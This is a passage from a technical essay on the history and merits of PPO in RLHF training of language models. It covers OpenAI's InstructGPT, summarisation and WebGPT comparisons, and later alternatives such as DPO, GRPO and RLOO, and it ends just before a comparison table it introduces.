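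One of PPO's inventors, Alec Radford, was also an author of Ziegler and colleagues' paper, and another, Prafulla Dhariwal, was the first-named author of the code library they used. These links don't prove how the team came to choose PPO, and no participant seems to have described the decision in print. But a working implementation, defaults that colleagues trusted, and one of the inventors on the team would be enough to explain it.

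John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper and a co-founder of OpenAI, is the person most often associated with PPO's use in ChatGPT, but he describes a smaller role in its adoption. On the podcast Talk RL, he said that he wasn't a core contributor to InstructGPT and had mostly helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure and some of the training details. He also said that he moved into human feedback after GPT-3. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him and that he redirected his own and his team's work only after GPT-3. Ziegler and colleagues had published their PPO experiments before GPT-3 existed. The presence of Schulman, who later led the creation of ChatGPT, could help explain why OpenAI kept PPO and got it working at scale. It can't explain why the GPT-2 team chose PPO, except through the algorithm and code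 that he and his colleagues had already produced.

Schulman doesn't claim that PPO was indispensable, either. Patel asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman answered that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning, by repeatedly having people edit the model's answers and training it to imitate the results. He thought a single round of imitating human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to fit text that it would not have produced itself. His answer is a recollection and a guess, not an experimental result. Still, PPO's lead inventor emphasised repeated training on the model's own output, and on Talk RL he rated data quality above many algorithmic details.

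Imitation explains much of PPO's use after 2020. Ouyang and colleagues followed Stiennon and colleagues, who had followed Ziegler and colleagues. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had both worked on the GPT-2 experiments. Bai and colleagues write that there is "no good reason" to use the reward model's score directly as the reward. They did so for simplicity because earlier work had, although they suspected that punishing bad answers more heavily would work better. They may well have adopted PPO because earlier work used it too, although they don't say so.

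Open-source code helped PPO spread. Ziegler and colleagues released theirs, and an early public library for training GPT-2 with reinforcement learning modelled its PPO trainer on their paper. Once such libraries existed, someone could start trying RLHF with PPO in an afternoon, while any other algorithm required writing and debugging new code. Success with PPO then led to more tutorials, more settings known to work and more papers that used it, whether or not it was the best choice.

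On this evidence, PPO was OpenAI's standard algorithm, worked well enough on GPT-2, and spread as part of a recipe that people had good reason to copy. Its technical merits made it a sensible first choice, but they don't explain why researchers took so long to test it against simpler methods.

### The first departures

In its July 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta described PPO as the standard algorithm in the RLHF literature, but it used a simpler method, rejection sampling, for most of its rounds of training. Rejection sampling trains the model to imitate the answers that best-of-n sampling selects. Meta applied PPO only in the last stage, starting from a model that had already gone through rejection sampling, so PPO was not responsible for all of Llama 2-Chat's improvement from human preferences.

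A year later Meta dropped PPO from the published recipe. Llama 3 used rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers without a reward model or value model during that stage. Meta said it had tried PPO and similar algorithms and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following. Meta justified its choice by comparing DPO with an alternative, which was missing from PPO's adoption, but it didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how well it had tuned PPO.

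Google used a variant of REINFORCE instead of PPO to train Gemma, its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its report of early 2024 describes training a reward model on human preferences and using a KL penalty when training the policy, but doesn't explain the choice of algorithm. Given the earlier work on Sparrow, Google's researchers may never have depended on PPO in the first place.

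The most influential change came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose DeepSeekMath paper introduced GRPO in February 2024. GRPO drops the value model, which DeepSeek said takes memory and computation and is difficult to train to predict accurately at every token. When DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it again cited lower training costs.

GRPO started in mathematics, but DeepSeek also used it with reward models of human preference, including in DeepSeek-V2 and V3. Lambert now calls GRPO the "go-to algorithm" for reinforcement learning on language models, though a table in the same lecture still lists PPO as popular for general RLHF and GRPO for reasoning.

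GRPO is also a smaller departure from PPO than REINFORCE, which Gemma used, or DPO, which Llama 3 used. It keeps one of PPO's two main components, the probability ratios with clipping, and drops the other. Lambert sums it up as PPO "minus the value function".

### Changes to clipping in 2025

Other Chinese developers then revised the clipped objective that GRPO had kept from PPO. They were responding mostly to problems in long reasoning runs with verifiable rewards, where a small instability can grow over thousands of tokens and many updates.

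Alibaba's Qwen team introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) in July 2025. PPO and GRPO compute a separate probability ratio for each token, whereas GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a four-token answer with ratios of 1.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, the GSPO ratio is the fourth root of 1.17, or about 1.04. One unusual token has much less influence, and clipping applies to the whole answer. The team reported that GRPO training could collapse irreversibly in very large models. The problem was especially serious in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A small update can send a token through different parameters and change its probability sharply. GSPO avoided this, and Alibaba credited it with improvements in its Qwen3 models.

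MiniMax, another Chinese company, found a different problem while training its M1 reasoning model. Words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, were rare at first. When an update made them more likely, their ratios soon passed the clipping limit and they stopped contributing to training. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps a token's weight instead of removing its gradient. In the earlier example, PPO stopped pushing up a good token once its ratio had reached 1.3. CISPO with the same limit would keep pushing it up, with a weight of 1.2. Lambert adds that developers can set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, which allows larger increases and encourages exploration.

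Developers wrote these reports about their own models. The reports are good evidence that clipping details matter in long training runs on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about training on human preferences, which usually involves shorter answers and a reward model that gives developers a reason to stop early.

### Who still uses PPO?

Some groups kept PPO or came back to it. For Tülu 3, in late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO for preference data and PPO for the stage with verifiable rewards, which involved no human judgement. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 project that trained base models directly on reasoning problems, used plain PPO with no KL penalty and with λ set to 1, so the value model served only as a baseline.

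DeepSeek had removed the value model partly because it is hard to train, but ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued for keeping it. In April 2025 its researchers published VAPO, a modified PPO for long reasoning problems. They agreed that value models are hard to train and that a poor one can ruin a training run, but thought a good one could ultimately produce better results because it can assign credit to individual steps, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Their remedies included training the value model before the policy starts to change and using different values of λ for the policy and the value model.

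DeepSeek was still using GRPO in December 2025, when its V3.2 report described several changes to keep the algorithm stable at larger scale. Recipes published that year include GRPO, several modifications of it, and a smaller number of methods that keep PPO's value model. No large developer that publishes its methods appears to have returned to the 2022 recipe unchanged.

Developers of the most widely used models have stopped publishing which optimiser they use. OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-4 report of March 2023 that it had used RLHF, but withheld details of the training method, citing competition and safety. When it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said that it had trained them with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for its o3 reasoning model, but didn't name an algorithm. In their documents for Claude and Gemini, Anthropic and Google have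 likewise mentioned training on human feedback without specifying the optimiser. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that did the most to make PPO the default, still uses it.

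## What do OpenAI's own comparisons show?

OpenAI has stopped naming its optimiser, but between 2020 and 2022 it published detailed comparisons of the models that led to ChatGPT. These comparisons are the closest public evidence about ChatGPT itself, because they used OpenAI's own base models, labellers and code.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, the SFT model, a PPO model, and InstructGPT, which is a PPO model that was also trained on GPT-3's original data. Labellers judged every version against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

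Labellers preferred PPO's outputs most, followed by those of SFT, GPT-3 with a good prompt, and plain GPT-3. Adding GPT-3's pretraining data to PPO training made little difference to their preferences. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, gave similar rankings. The order also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which matters because prompts written for InstructGPT might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

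At 175 billion parameters, the paper gives these win rates, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Preferred model | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with worked examples | 71% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | SFT model | 73.4% ± 2 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |
| SFT model | GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 70.2% ± 2 |
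| SFT model | GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 73.2% ± 2 |

FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classification and translation, rewritten as instructions. The last two rows isolate the effect of data fairly well, because all three models started from the same base model and were trained with supervised learning. Training on about a million examples from FLAN or T0 produced a worse assistant than training on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts resembling customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues note that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

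SFT accounts for an estimated 40% of InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3, and the reward model and PPO together for about 60%, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the two steps add up. The split has to be estimated because the SFT model's win rate over GPT-3 appears only as a bar on a chart. The estimate uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 is equivalent to odds of 5.7 to 1, and its odds against the SFT model were 2.8 to 1. Dividing 5.7 by 2.8 gives the SFT model odds of about 2 to 1 against GPT-3, a win rate of 67%.

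I wouldn't rely too heavily on that split, because the model's assumption that the odds multiply doesn't hold exactly.

The same arithmetic predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88% of the time, but the measured rates were 78% and 79%. If the direct comparison with GPT-3 was also closer than the arithmetic predicts, the estimate that the SFT model beat GPT-3 67% of the time is too low. GPT-3 also got lower quality ratings than the FLAN and T0 models, which the SFT model beat 70% and 73% of the time, so the SFT model probably beat GPT-3 at least as often. That would mean the step from GPT-3 to the SFT model and the step from the SFT model to InstructGPT contributed about equally.

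PPO can't be credited with all of the second half, because the later step also added new data and used more computation. The SFT model had never trained on the labellers' rankings for 33,000 prompts. At the largest size, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is 10^15 operations a second for a day) and the PPO run took 60, though both are tiny next to the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues would have had to train another model on the same rankings by some other method to isolate PPO's effect.

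The SFT baseline also relied partly on preference data. OpenAI trained the SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations and picked the final version by its reward-model score. The models overfitted after one pass, judging by how well they predicted unseen demonstrations, but labellers preferred models that had trained for longer. Selection by the reward model had therefore already improved the SFT baseline before PPO began.

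### A small model preferred to a large one

In the paper's best-known result, labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On these prompts, a modest amount of fine-tuning helped more than a hundredfold increase in size.

This comparison is much weaker evidence that the base model doesn't matter, because it compares a fine-tuned small model with a large model that had no fine-tuning. Measuring the effect of the base model would require fine-tuning both in the same way. The small model's training also relied on a larger model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model more than four times its size.

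The measure also favours some abilities over others. A labeller can easily see that GPT-3 has ignored a request and simply continued the text, but may not notice that a fluent answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most of the PPO models were more truthful than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

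Some of InstructGPT's abilities must have come from pretraining. More than 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, yet the largest InstructGPT could write a short story in French and answer questions about computer code. GPT-3 could do such things too, but needed more careful prompting. Fine-tuning seems to have made existing abilities easier to call on, which would also explain why worked examples in the prompt closed so much of the gap. Two of the researchers had found that prompt in a competition where each spent an hour trying out ideas.

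### Summarising Reddit posts

OpenAI's earlier paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compares models of different sizes on a single, narrower task, summarising Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues trained supervised models with up to 13 billion parameters to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had added to about 123,000 of their own posts. They also collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons, trained reward models on them, and used PPO to train policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

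Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the supervised model ten times its size. Unlike the headline result for InstructGPT, this comparison is between two fine-tuned models, so it is better evidence of how the training method and data compare with size. Size still helped, as the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model did significantly better than the smaller one.

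The PPO models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their lead over the supervised model at 6.7 billion parameters. After a statistical correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. In a separate rating, 45% of its summaries received the top score for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

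The supervised models were at a disadvantage that these figures don't show. They learned from a filtered set of Reddit users' summaries, and a model that imitates those summaries perfectly should win only about half of its comparisons with them. The PPO models benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required paying labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for the supervised model to imitate, but they considered this too expensive. Their result therefore shows that the combination of human comparisons, a reward model and PPO beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but some of the gain may come from better data.

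OpenAI ran one experiment that changed the reward and kept the optimiser fixed. It drew many summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and kept the one that scored highest, either on a reward model or on the automatic metric ROUGE. As the number of summaries grew, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model. The choice of reward therefore made a large difference, even with the same policy and selection method.

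*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a paper from outside OpenAI, reproduced the summarisation results with Pythia, an openly available family of base models, at several sizes. This suggests that the original results didn't depend on some undisclosed property of OpenAI's models or code. It doesn't show that PPO was necessary, because the reproduction also used PPO.

### Best-of-n sampling

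Best-of-n sampling, the method used in the ROUGE experiment, is also the best tool in OpenAI's papers for separating the reward model's contribution from PPO's. The SFT model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, without any update to the policy. If the chosen answer is better than a typical SFT answer, the improvement must come from the reward model's selection, since the SFT model could already write that answer.

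If the SFT model produces an excellent answer 5% of the time and the reward model always scores excellent answers above the rest, best-of-16 will return an excellent answer 56% of the time and best-of-64 will return one 96% of the time. But if the SFT model produces one only once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-64 will find one for fewer than 1% of prompts. PPO can in principle do better in that case, because each round of training makes good answers more likely and the next round builds on that improvement. PPO also does most of its extra computation once, during training, while best-of-64 has to generate 64 answers for every prompt.

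OpenAI compared PPO with best-of-64 sampling in *WebGPT*, whose models answered questions from a Reddit forum after searching the web. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-based browser and about 21,500 comparisons between answers. They trained a 175-billion-parameter model to imitate the demonstrations, then applied each method to that model, using the same reward model for both. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the PPO model's answers. Combining the methods brought little benefit over best-of-64 alone, and OpenAI left PPO out of its main WebGPT models.

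In this experiment, the reward model could produce a larger gain without PPO than with it, so the gain over imitation doesn't measure what PPO itself adds. PPO may still have been a reasonable choice for a product, because best-of-64 used far more computation per answer.

The researchers suggest several reasons for PPO's weaker showing. Best-of-n sampling with 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites and judge afterwards which had been useful. The comparisons used to train the reward model came mostly from imitation and best-of-n models, so it may have been less reliable on the kinds of answers PPO produced. PPO also needed tuning, unlike best-of-n. Some of these are general advantages of best-of-n, but the mismatch in the reward model's training data is specific to this project, and another project might have found a smaller gap.

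To see how the benefit grew with n without collecting new labels each time, the researchers used a neat piece of counting. They drew N answers to each question and sorted them from worst to best by the reward model's score. If someone then picks n of them at random, the probability that answer number i is the best of the group is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the second wins two, the third wins one, and the worst never wins. Weighting each answer's quality by these probabilities gives the expected result for best-of-2, and the same four answers can be reused for other values of n. The researchers measured quality with a second reward model, trained on separate data, so that best-of-n wouldn't get credit for exploiting errors in the first.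 The estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64.

The same project's results allow a rough comparison of the optimiser with data and model size. A one-point difference on the reward model's scale corresponds to a 73% win rate, so PPO's 58% corresponds to a gain of about 0.32 points and best-of-64's 68% to about 0.75. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13 points, and doubling its parameters by about 0.09. PPO's gain was therefore equivalent to two to three doublings of the demonstrations, or three to four of the model's size. These conversions mix human judgements with reward-model scores, and the trend for model size was noisy, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They still suggest that PPO's contribution was useful but fairly modest.

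The researchers closed much of the gap they had first seen between PPO and the SFT baseline, which learns by imitation, just by adjusting how long the baseline trained and how randomly it chose its words. Comparing a carefully tuned PPO model with a hastily trained SFT model can easily make the difference in tuning look like a benefit of reinforcement learning.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

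Two models that OpenAI sold in 2022 seem at first to provide the missing comparison. According to OpenAI's index of models for researchers, it trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had given the top rating, 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Many outsiders had assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model until OpenAI published the index. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

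OpenAI used labellers' judgements of the model's own answers to train both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so the comparison is not between training with and without human feedback. For text-davinci-002, people chose the best answers and the model learned to imitate them, which resembles best-of-n sampling with a human judge followed by further training. For text-davinci-003, OpenAI trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then used PPO to train the policy against that reward model.

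Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested both. Scale is a company that employs people to label data. Its results were mixed:

| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying 250 Yelp reviews, four examples in the prompt | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
| The same task with no examples | Much lower | More than 30% higher than 002 |
| Average length of a one-sentence summary | 23 words | 42 words |

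The difference in the first row is 11 reviews out of 250, which could easily be chance. The second row is more informative. Without examples, text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 with them, so the older model could already do the task but needed to be shown what was wanted. Scale also found that the newer model was much better at writing rhyming poems. When both models explained their classifications, Scale's workers preferred the newer model's explanations about 75% of the time in a sample of 100, even though only the older model had an example to follow.

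Differences in length make any such preference harder to interpret. In a test on 60 Wikipedia introductions, text-davinci-003 wrote summaries about 65% longer under identical prompts. Scale judged the extra text useful in most cases, but also called the summaries wordy. Scale had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it had supplied OpenAI with human feedback for the new model and ran the tests on a product it was selling.

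Even a larger and more independent test would have left the cause unclear. OpenAI warned in its model index that its models generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even two models made by the same method might have trained on different data. It is also unclear whether the two models compared here started from the same model, or whether OpenAI ran PPO on top of the fine-tuning that had produced text-davinci-002. Any difference between them could come from PPO, newer data, a better starting point, or some mixture of these.

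### Schulman on data quality

On Talk RL, the host asked Schulman whether human feedback was harder to use than a programmed reward. He said it meant constantly building new datasets, and that often "the data quality there matters more than various algorithmic details". He was speaking from experience and cited no experiment, but as PPO's lead inventor he had less reason than most people to play down the algorithm.

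His main concern about quality was consistent biases, such as people's preference for long answers, rather than random mistakes. He thought a large, noisy dataset could be as good as a smaller, clean one. OpenAI's papers partly support this view. When Stiennon and colleagues discarded labels that the labellers had been unsure about, the reward model generally became less accurate. Removing the labellers who most often disagreed with the researchers didn't help either.

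They thought it did matter whether labellers were judging the right thing. In Ziegler and colleagues' earlier project, labellers had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the text, and the researchers thought many of the results were poor. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work, until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a test set, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. Both projects used PPO, and the later one produced much better summaries. But it also had larger models and a separate value network, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the labels.

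None of these papers reports a run in which OpenAI replaced PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm and kept the data, reward model and starting model the same. Ouyang and colleagues listed the choice of algorithm as an open question and suggested trying expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly searches for better answers and learns to imitate them, or simply imitating the better answers from the comparison data. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released text-davinci-002, which was trained partly to imitate top-rated answers, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison of that method with PPO under the same conditions.

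## Do simpler policy-gradient methods do as well as PPO?

In 2024, outside researchers began comparing PPO with simpler policy-gradient methods on the same data. When the answers are fairly short and a reward model scores them, the simpler methods usually match PPO and often beat it. The size of their advantage is much less certain, because some of the PPO runs in these comparisons were poor. Long training runs on problems with checkable answers have since made PPO's clipping, and perhaps its value model, useful again.

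### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE dates from 1992. It moves the policy's parameters in the direction

average of [ (R − b) × ∇ log π(answer | prompt) ]

where R is the reward for the whole answer, after the KL penalty, and b is a baseline. The formula looks much like the basic one behind PPO, but it has one advantage, R − b, for the entire answer. Every token in a good answer gets the same push upwards, including any bad ones.

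The baseline reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction. Suppose the rewards for a prompt all fall between 8 and 10. With no baseline, training pushes up the probability of every answer it samples, and the better ones gain only because training pushes them slightly harder. With a baseline of 9, training raises the probability of answers that score above 9 and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Subtracting the same number from every reward adds no bias, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so pushing them all equally cancels out on average.

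The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training, which takes no account of the prompt. If the overall average is 0.5 but a typical answer to an easy prompt earns 0.9, a below-par answer worth 0.8 still becomes more likely. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) fixes this by sampling k answers to each prompt and comparing each one with the rest:

RLOO advantage = R − average reward of the other k − 1 answers

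Luo had used the same idea for image captions in 2020. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's method, compares each answer with the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

GRPO advantage = (R − average reward of all k answers) / standard deviation of the k rewards

If the best of four answers to a prompt has a reward of 1 and the other three average 0.33, its RLOO advantage is the difference, 0.67. GRPO subtracts the average of all four rewards (0.5) and divides by their standard deviation (0.33), which gives the same answer an advantage of 1.51.

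| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.90 |

For this prompt, the two methods' advantages differ only in scale, with GRPO's about 2.3 times as large as RLOO's. The methods differ more across prompts. If the four rewards were ten times closer together (0.55, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.47), the RLOO advantages would shrink to a tenth of their size, while the GRPO advantages would stay the same. GRPO therefore gives as much weight to a prompt where the reward model scores the answers almost equally as to one where the scores differ widely. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero under both methods and the prompt provides no learning signal.

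REINFORCE and RLOO, like GRPO, need no value model. Their plain forms also omit the probability ratios and clipping that GRPO takes from PPO.

### The case against PPO

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Cohere or its research lab, argued that PPO guards against problems that RLHF mostly doesn't have.

Ahmadian and colleagues start from the observation that a fine-tuned language model, unlike the randomly initialised networks that PPO's inventors trained, already gives almost no probability to most of the text it could write. In an SFT version of Llama, they found that after the first token the model typically put about 60% of its probability on a single next token and over 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. With so few realistic options at each step, they expected gradients to be fairly stable. Earlier researchers had found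 REINFORCE too noisy for language, but they had mostly started from untrained or weak models.

They also point out that the reward arrives only when the answer is complete, and that the KL term, the only signal each token gets before then, isn't a meaningful reward. Like Ouyang and colleagues, they treat the whole answer as a single action, and they conclude that predicting the value of unfinished answers is unnecessary.

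Even when the reward comes only at the end of a response, a value model could in principle help by estimating how much each token contributed to it. A chess game also has a single result at the end, and a player learns more by working out which move lost it than by blaming every move equally. We need experiments to tell whether a value model's estimates are accurate enough to help.

### Taking PPO apart

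The parameter λ sets how far PPO relies on the value model's predictions partway through an answer. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH) with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with λ and was highest at 1, where the value model serves only as a baseline. In this setting, relying more on the value model's token-by-token estimates lowered the reward.

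They also switched off clipping, which made little difference to learning and may have improved it slightly. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in every combination of model and dataset they tested.

The clipping result is partly due to the training setup. Training used only two gradient steps per batch, compared with as many as 64 in other projects, and clipping never acts on the first step. The experiment shows that clipping is unnecessary when developers reuse their data very little, which is narrower than the claim that RLHF rarely needs clipping.

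For the main comparison, Ahmadian and colleagues used HH and TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit posts and summaries from OpenAI's summarisation work. GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with the reference summaries for TL;DR, or with the answers that people had preferred for HH. These are the win rates, in per cent:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
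| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RAFT trains the model to imitate its own best-scoring answers, much like Meta's rejection sampling. "Vanilla policy gradient" is essentially PPO with λ = 1 and no probability ratios or clipping. It still treats each token as an action and trains a network to predict rewards, so it is a useful midpoint between PPO and REINFORCE.

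On HH with Llama, RLOO beats PPO by 32 points. Moving from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient accounts for 20 of them. Treating the whole answer as one action and replacing the learned baseline with a moving average adds 3 more, and going from there to RLOO with four answers adds 9. On TL;DR, the same three steps add 2.8, 0.3 and 7.2 points.

The 20-point step matters most for judging PPO. Clipping probably explains little of it, since removing clipping alone changed almost nothing. Most of it presumably comes from raising λ to 1, which can be done within PPO, as OpenAI's WebGPT team did in 2021. Much of PPO's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from one common setting rather than from the algorithm itself.

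RLOO improves on REINFORCE, but sampling several answers to each prompt takes more time, as Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the improvement may come from training on more text. RLOO used its samples better than RAFT, which discards all but the best one. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell much further than RLOO's, because noise can easily change which answer comes first. RLOO's tolerance of noise is an advantage with human preference data, though the researchers didn't run the same test on PPO.

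### Was PPO badly tuned?

The HH results for Llama give good reason to think so. The PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, or about a dozen words. Answers averaged 39.1 tokens with vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 with REINFORCE and 60.6 with RLOO using four answers per prompt. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the answers people preferred in this dataset average 83 tokens, though that count used a different tokenizer.

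The reward model can't fully explain these short answers, because the other methods trained against the same one and wrote much more. PPO seems to have optimised badly. Even RAFT, which only imitates its own best outputs, beat it by 31 points. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, which is a small difference, but PPO has more settings to get wrong.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from PPO on the same dialogues, using Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers 57% of the time and the dataset's preferred answers 22% of the time, and called the rest ties. In the earlier experiment, PPO won only 32% of the time. Llama 2 is a better base model than the original Llama, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, but the base model probably doesn't explain all of it.

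Xu and colleagues also showed how much PPO's results can depend on choices that rarely appear in descriptions of the algorithm. They started with a basic version that used batches of 64, then standardised the advantages, then increased the batch size, and then let the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen. The HH column below gives scores from a reward model that they didn't use in training. The other columns give the share of programming problems solved, with five attempts per problem on APPS and a thousand on CodeContest.

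| Version | HH reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + standardised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On APPS, the basic version of PPO cut the score on introductory problems by more than half, but with all three changes PPO beat the SFT model on every measure. The paper's plausible rationale for the moving reference model is that on hard tasks the policy has to change a lot, and a KL penalty towards a frozen starting point holds it back.

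On the dialogue task, however, the three changes together raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718. They are therefore unlikely to explain what went wrong with PPO in *Back to Basics*, which already used large batches (512 answers or more). The value of λ and the learning rate are more likely causes.

Chai and colleagues at Baidu compared RLOO and PPO directly, and neither run appears to have failed. They trained Gemma-2B on TL;DR with both methods, using the same SFT model and reward model, and sampled four answers per prompt for RLOO. The SFT model scored −0.64, RLOO 0.81 and PPO 0.83. RLOO and PPO were practically tied, though the comparison covered only one small model and one dataset. Most of RLOO's settings were the same as PPO's, so RLOO may have been the less carefully tuned method here.

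They mainly studied a modified PPO that treats a run of several tokens as one action. They tried runs of 3, 5 and 10 tokens and the whole answer, and all of these got higher reward-model scores than ordinary PPO. With five-token actions, the TL;DR score rose from 0.83 to 1.40. Treating the whole answer as one action scored highest on TL;DR, while ten-token actions scored highest on HH.

These results support the view that a single token is too small a unit, but not dropping the value model, because the modified PPO kept it and scored well above RLOO. Part of the benefit may again come from λ. Chai and colleagues kept λ at 0.95, and a typical TL;DR summary has about 35 tokens, so in ordinary PPO about 17% of a change at the last token reaches the first token's advantage. With five-token actions, the summary has seven steps and about 74% of the change reaches the first advantage. Setting λ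 to 1 in ordinary PPO might have produced some of the same improvement.

PPO can also be fairly stable when implemented correctly. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* trained Pythia models on TL;DR, the same base models and task as in the comparison where PPO trailed REINFORCE by only three points. It used one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO at three model sizes, without tuning it, and repeated the training with four random seeds. Its 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

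But getting the code right took more than 20 details, and many of them could go wrong without any error message. For example, the reward model outputs a number after every token, but only the one at the end-of-text token is meaningful. In one sample answer that number was 0.65, while earlier ones went as low as −7.04. Code that reads the wrong position trains the policy on meaningless rewards. Dropout also has to be off, because otherwise the policy gives a token slightly different probabilities each time, and PPO's ratios differ from 1 before any training step has happened. A misread reward would hurt REINFORCE just as much, but faulty ratios affect only methods that use them.

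### Seventeen algorithms on equal budgets

Comparisons between algorithms are fairer when each one gets the same amount of tuning. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared seventeen methods this way in over 3,500 training runs. For each method they tried three values each of the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one setting specific to that method, which makes 27 combinations per task.

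They started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned for each task, and measured how often each trained model beat its starting point on 200 prompts. These are the win rates, according to an evaluator with 2 billion parameters and another with 7 billion:

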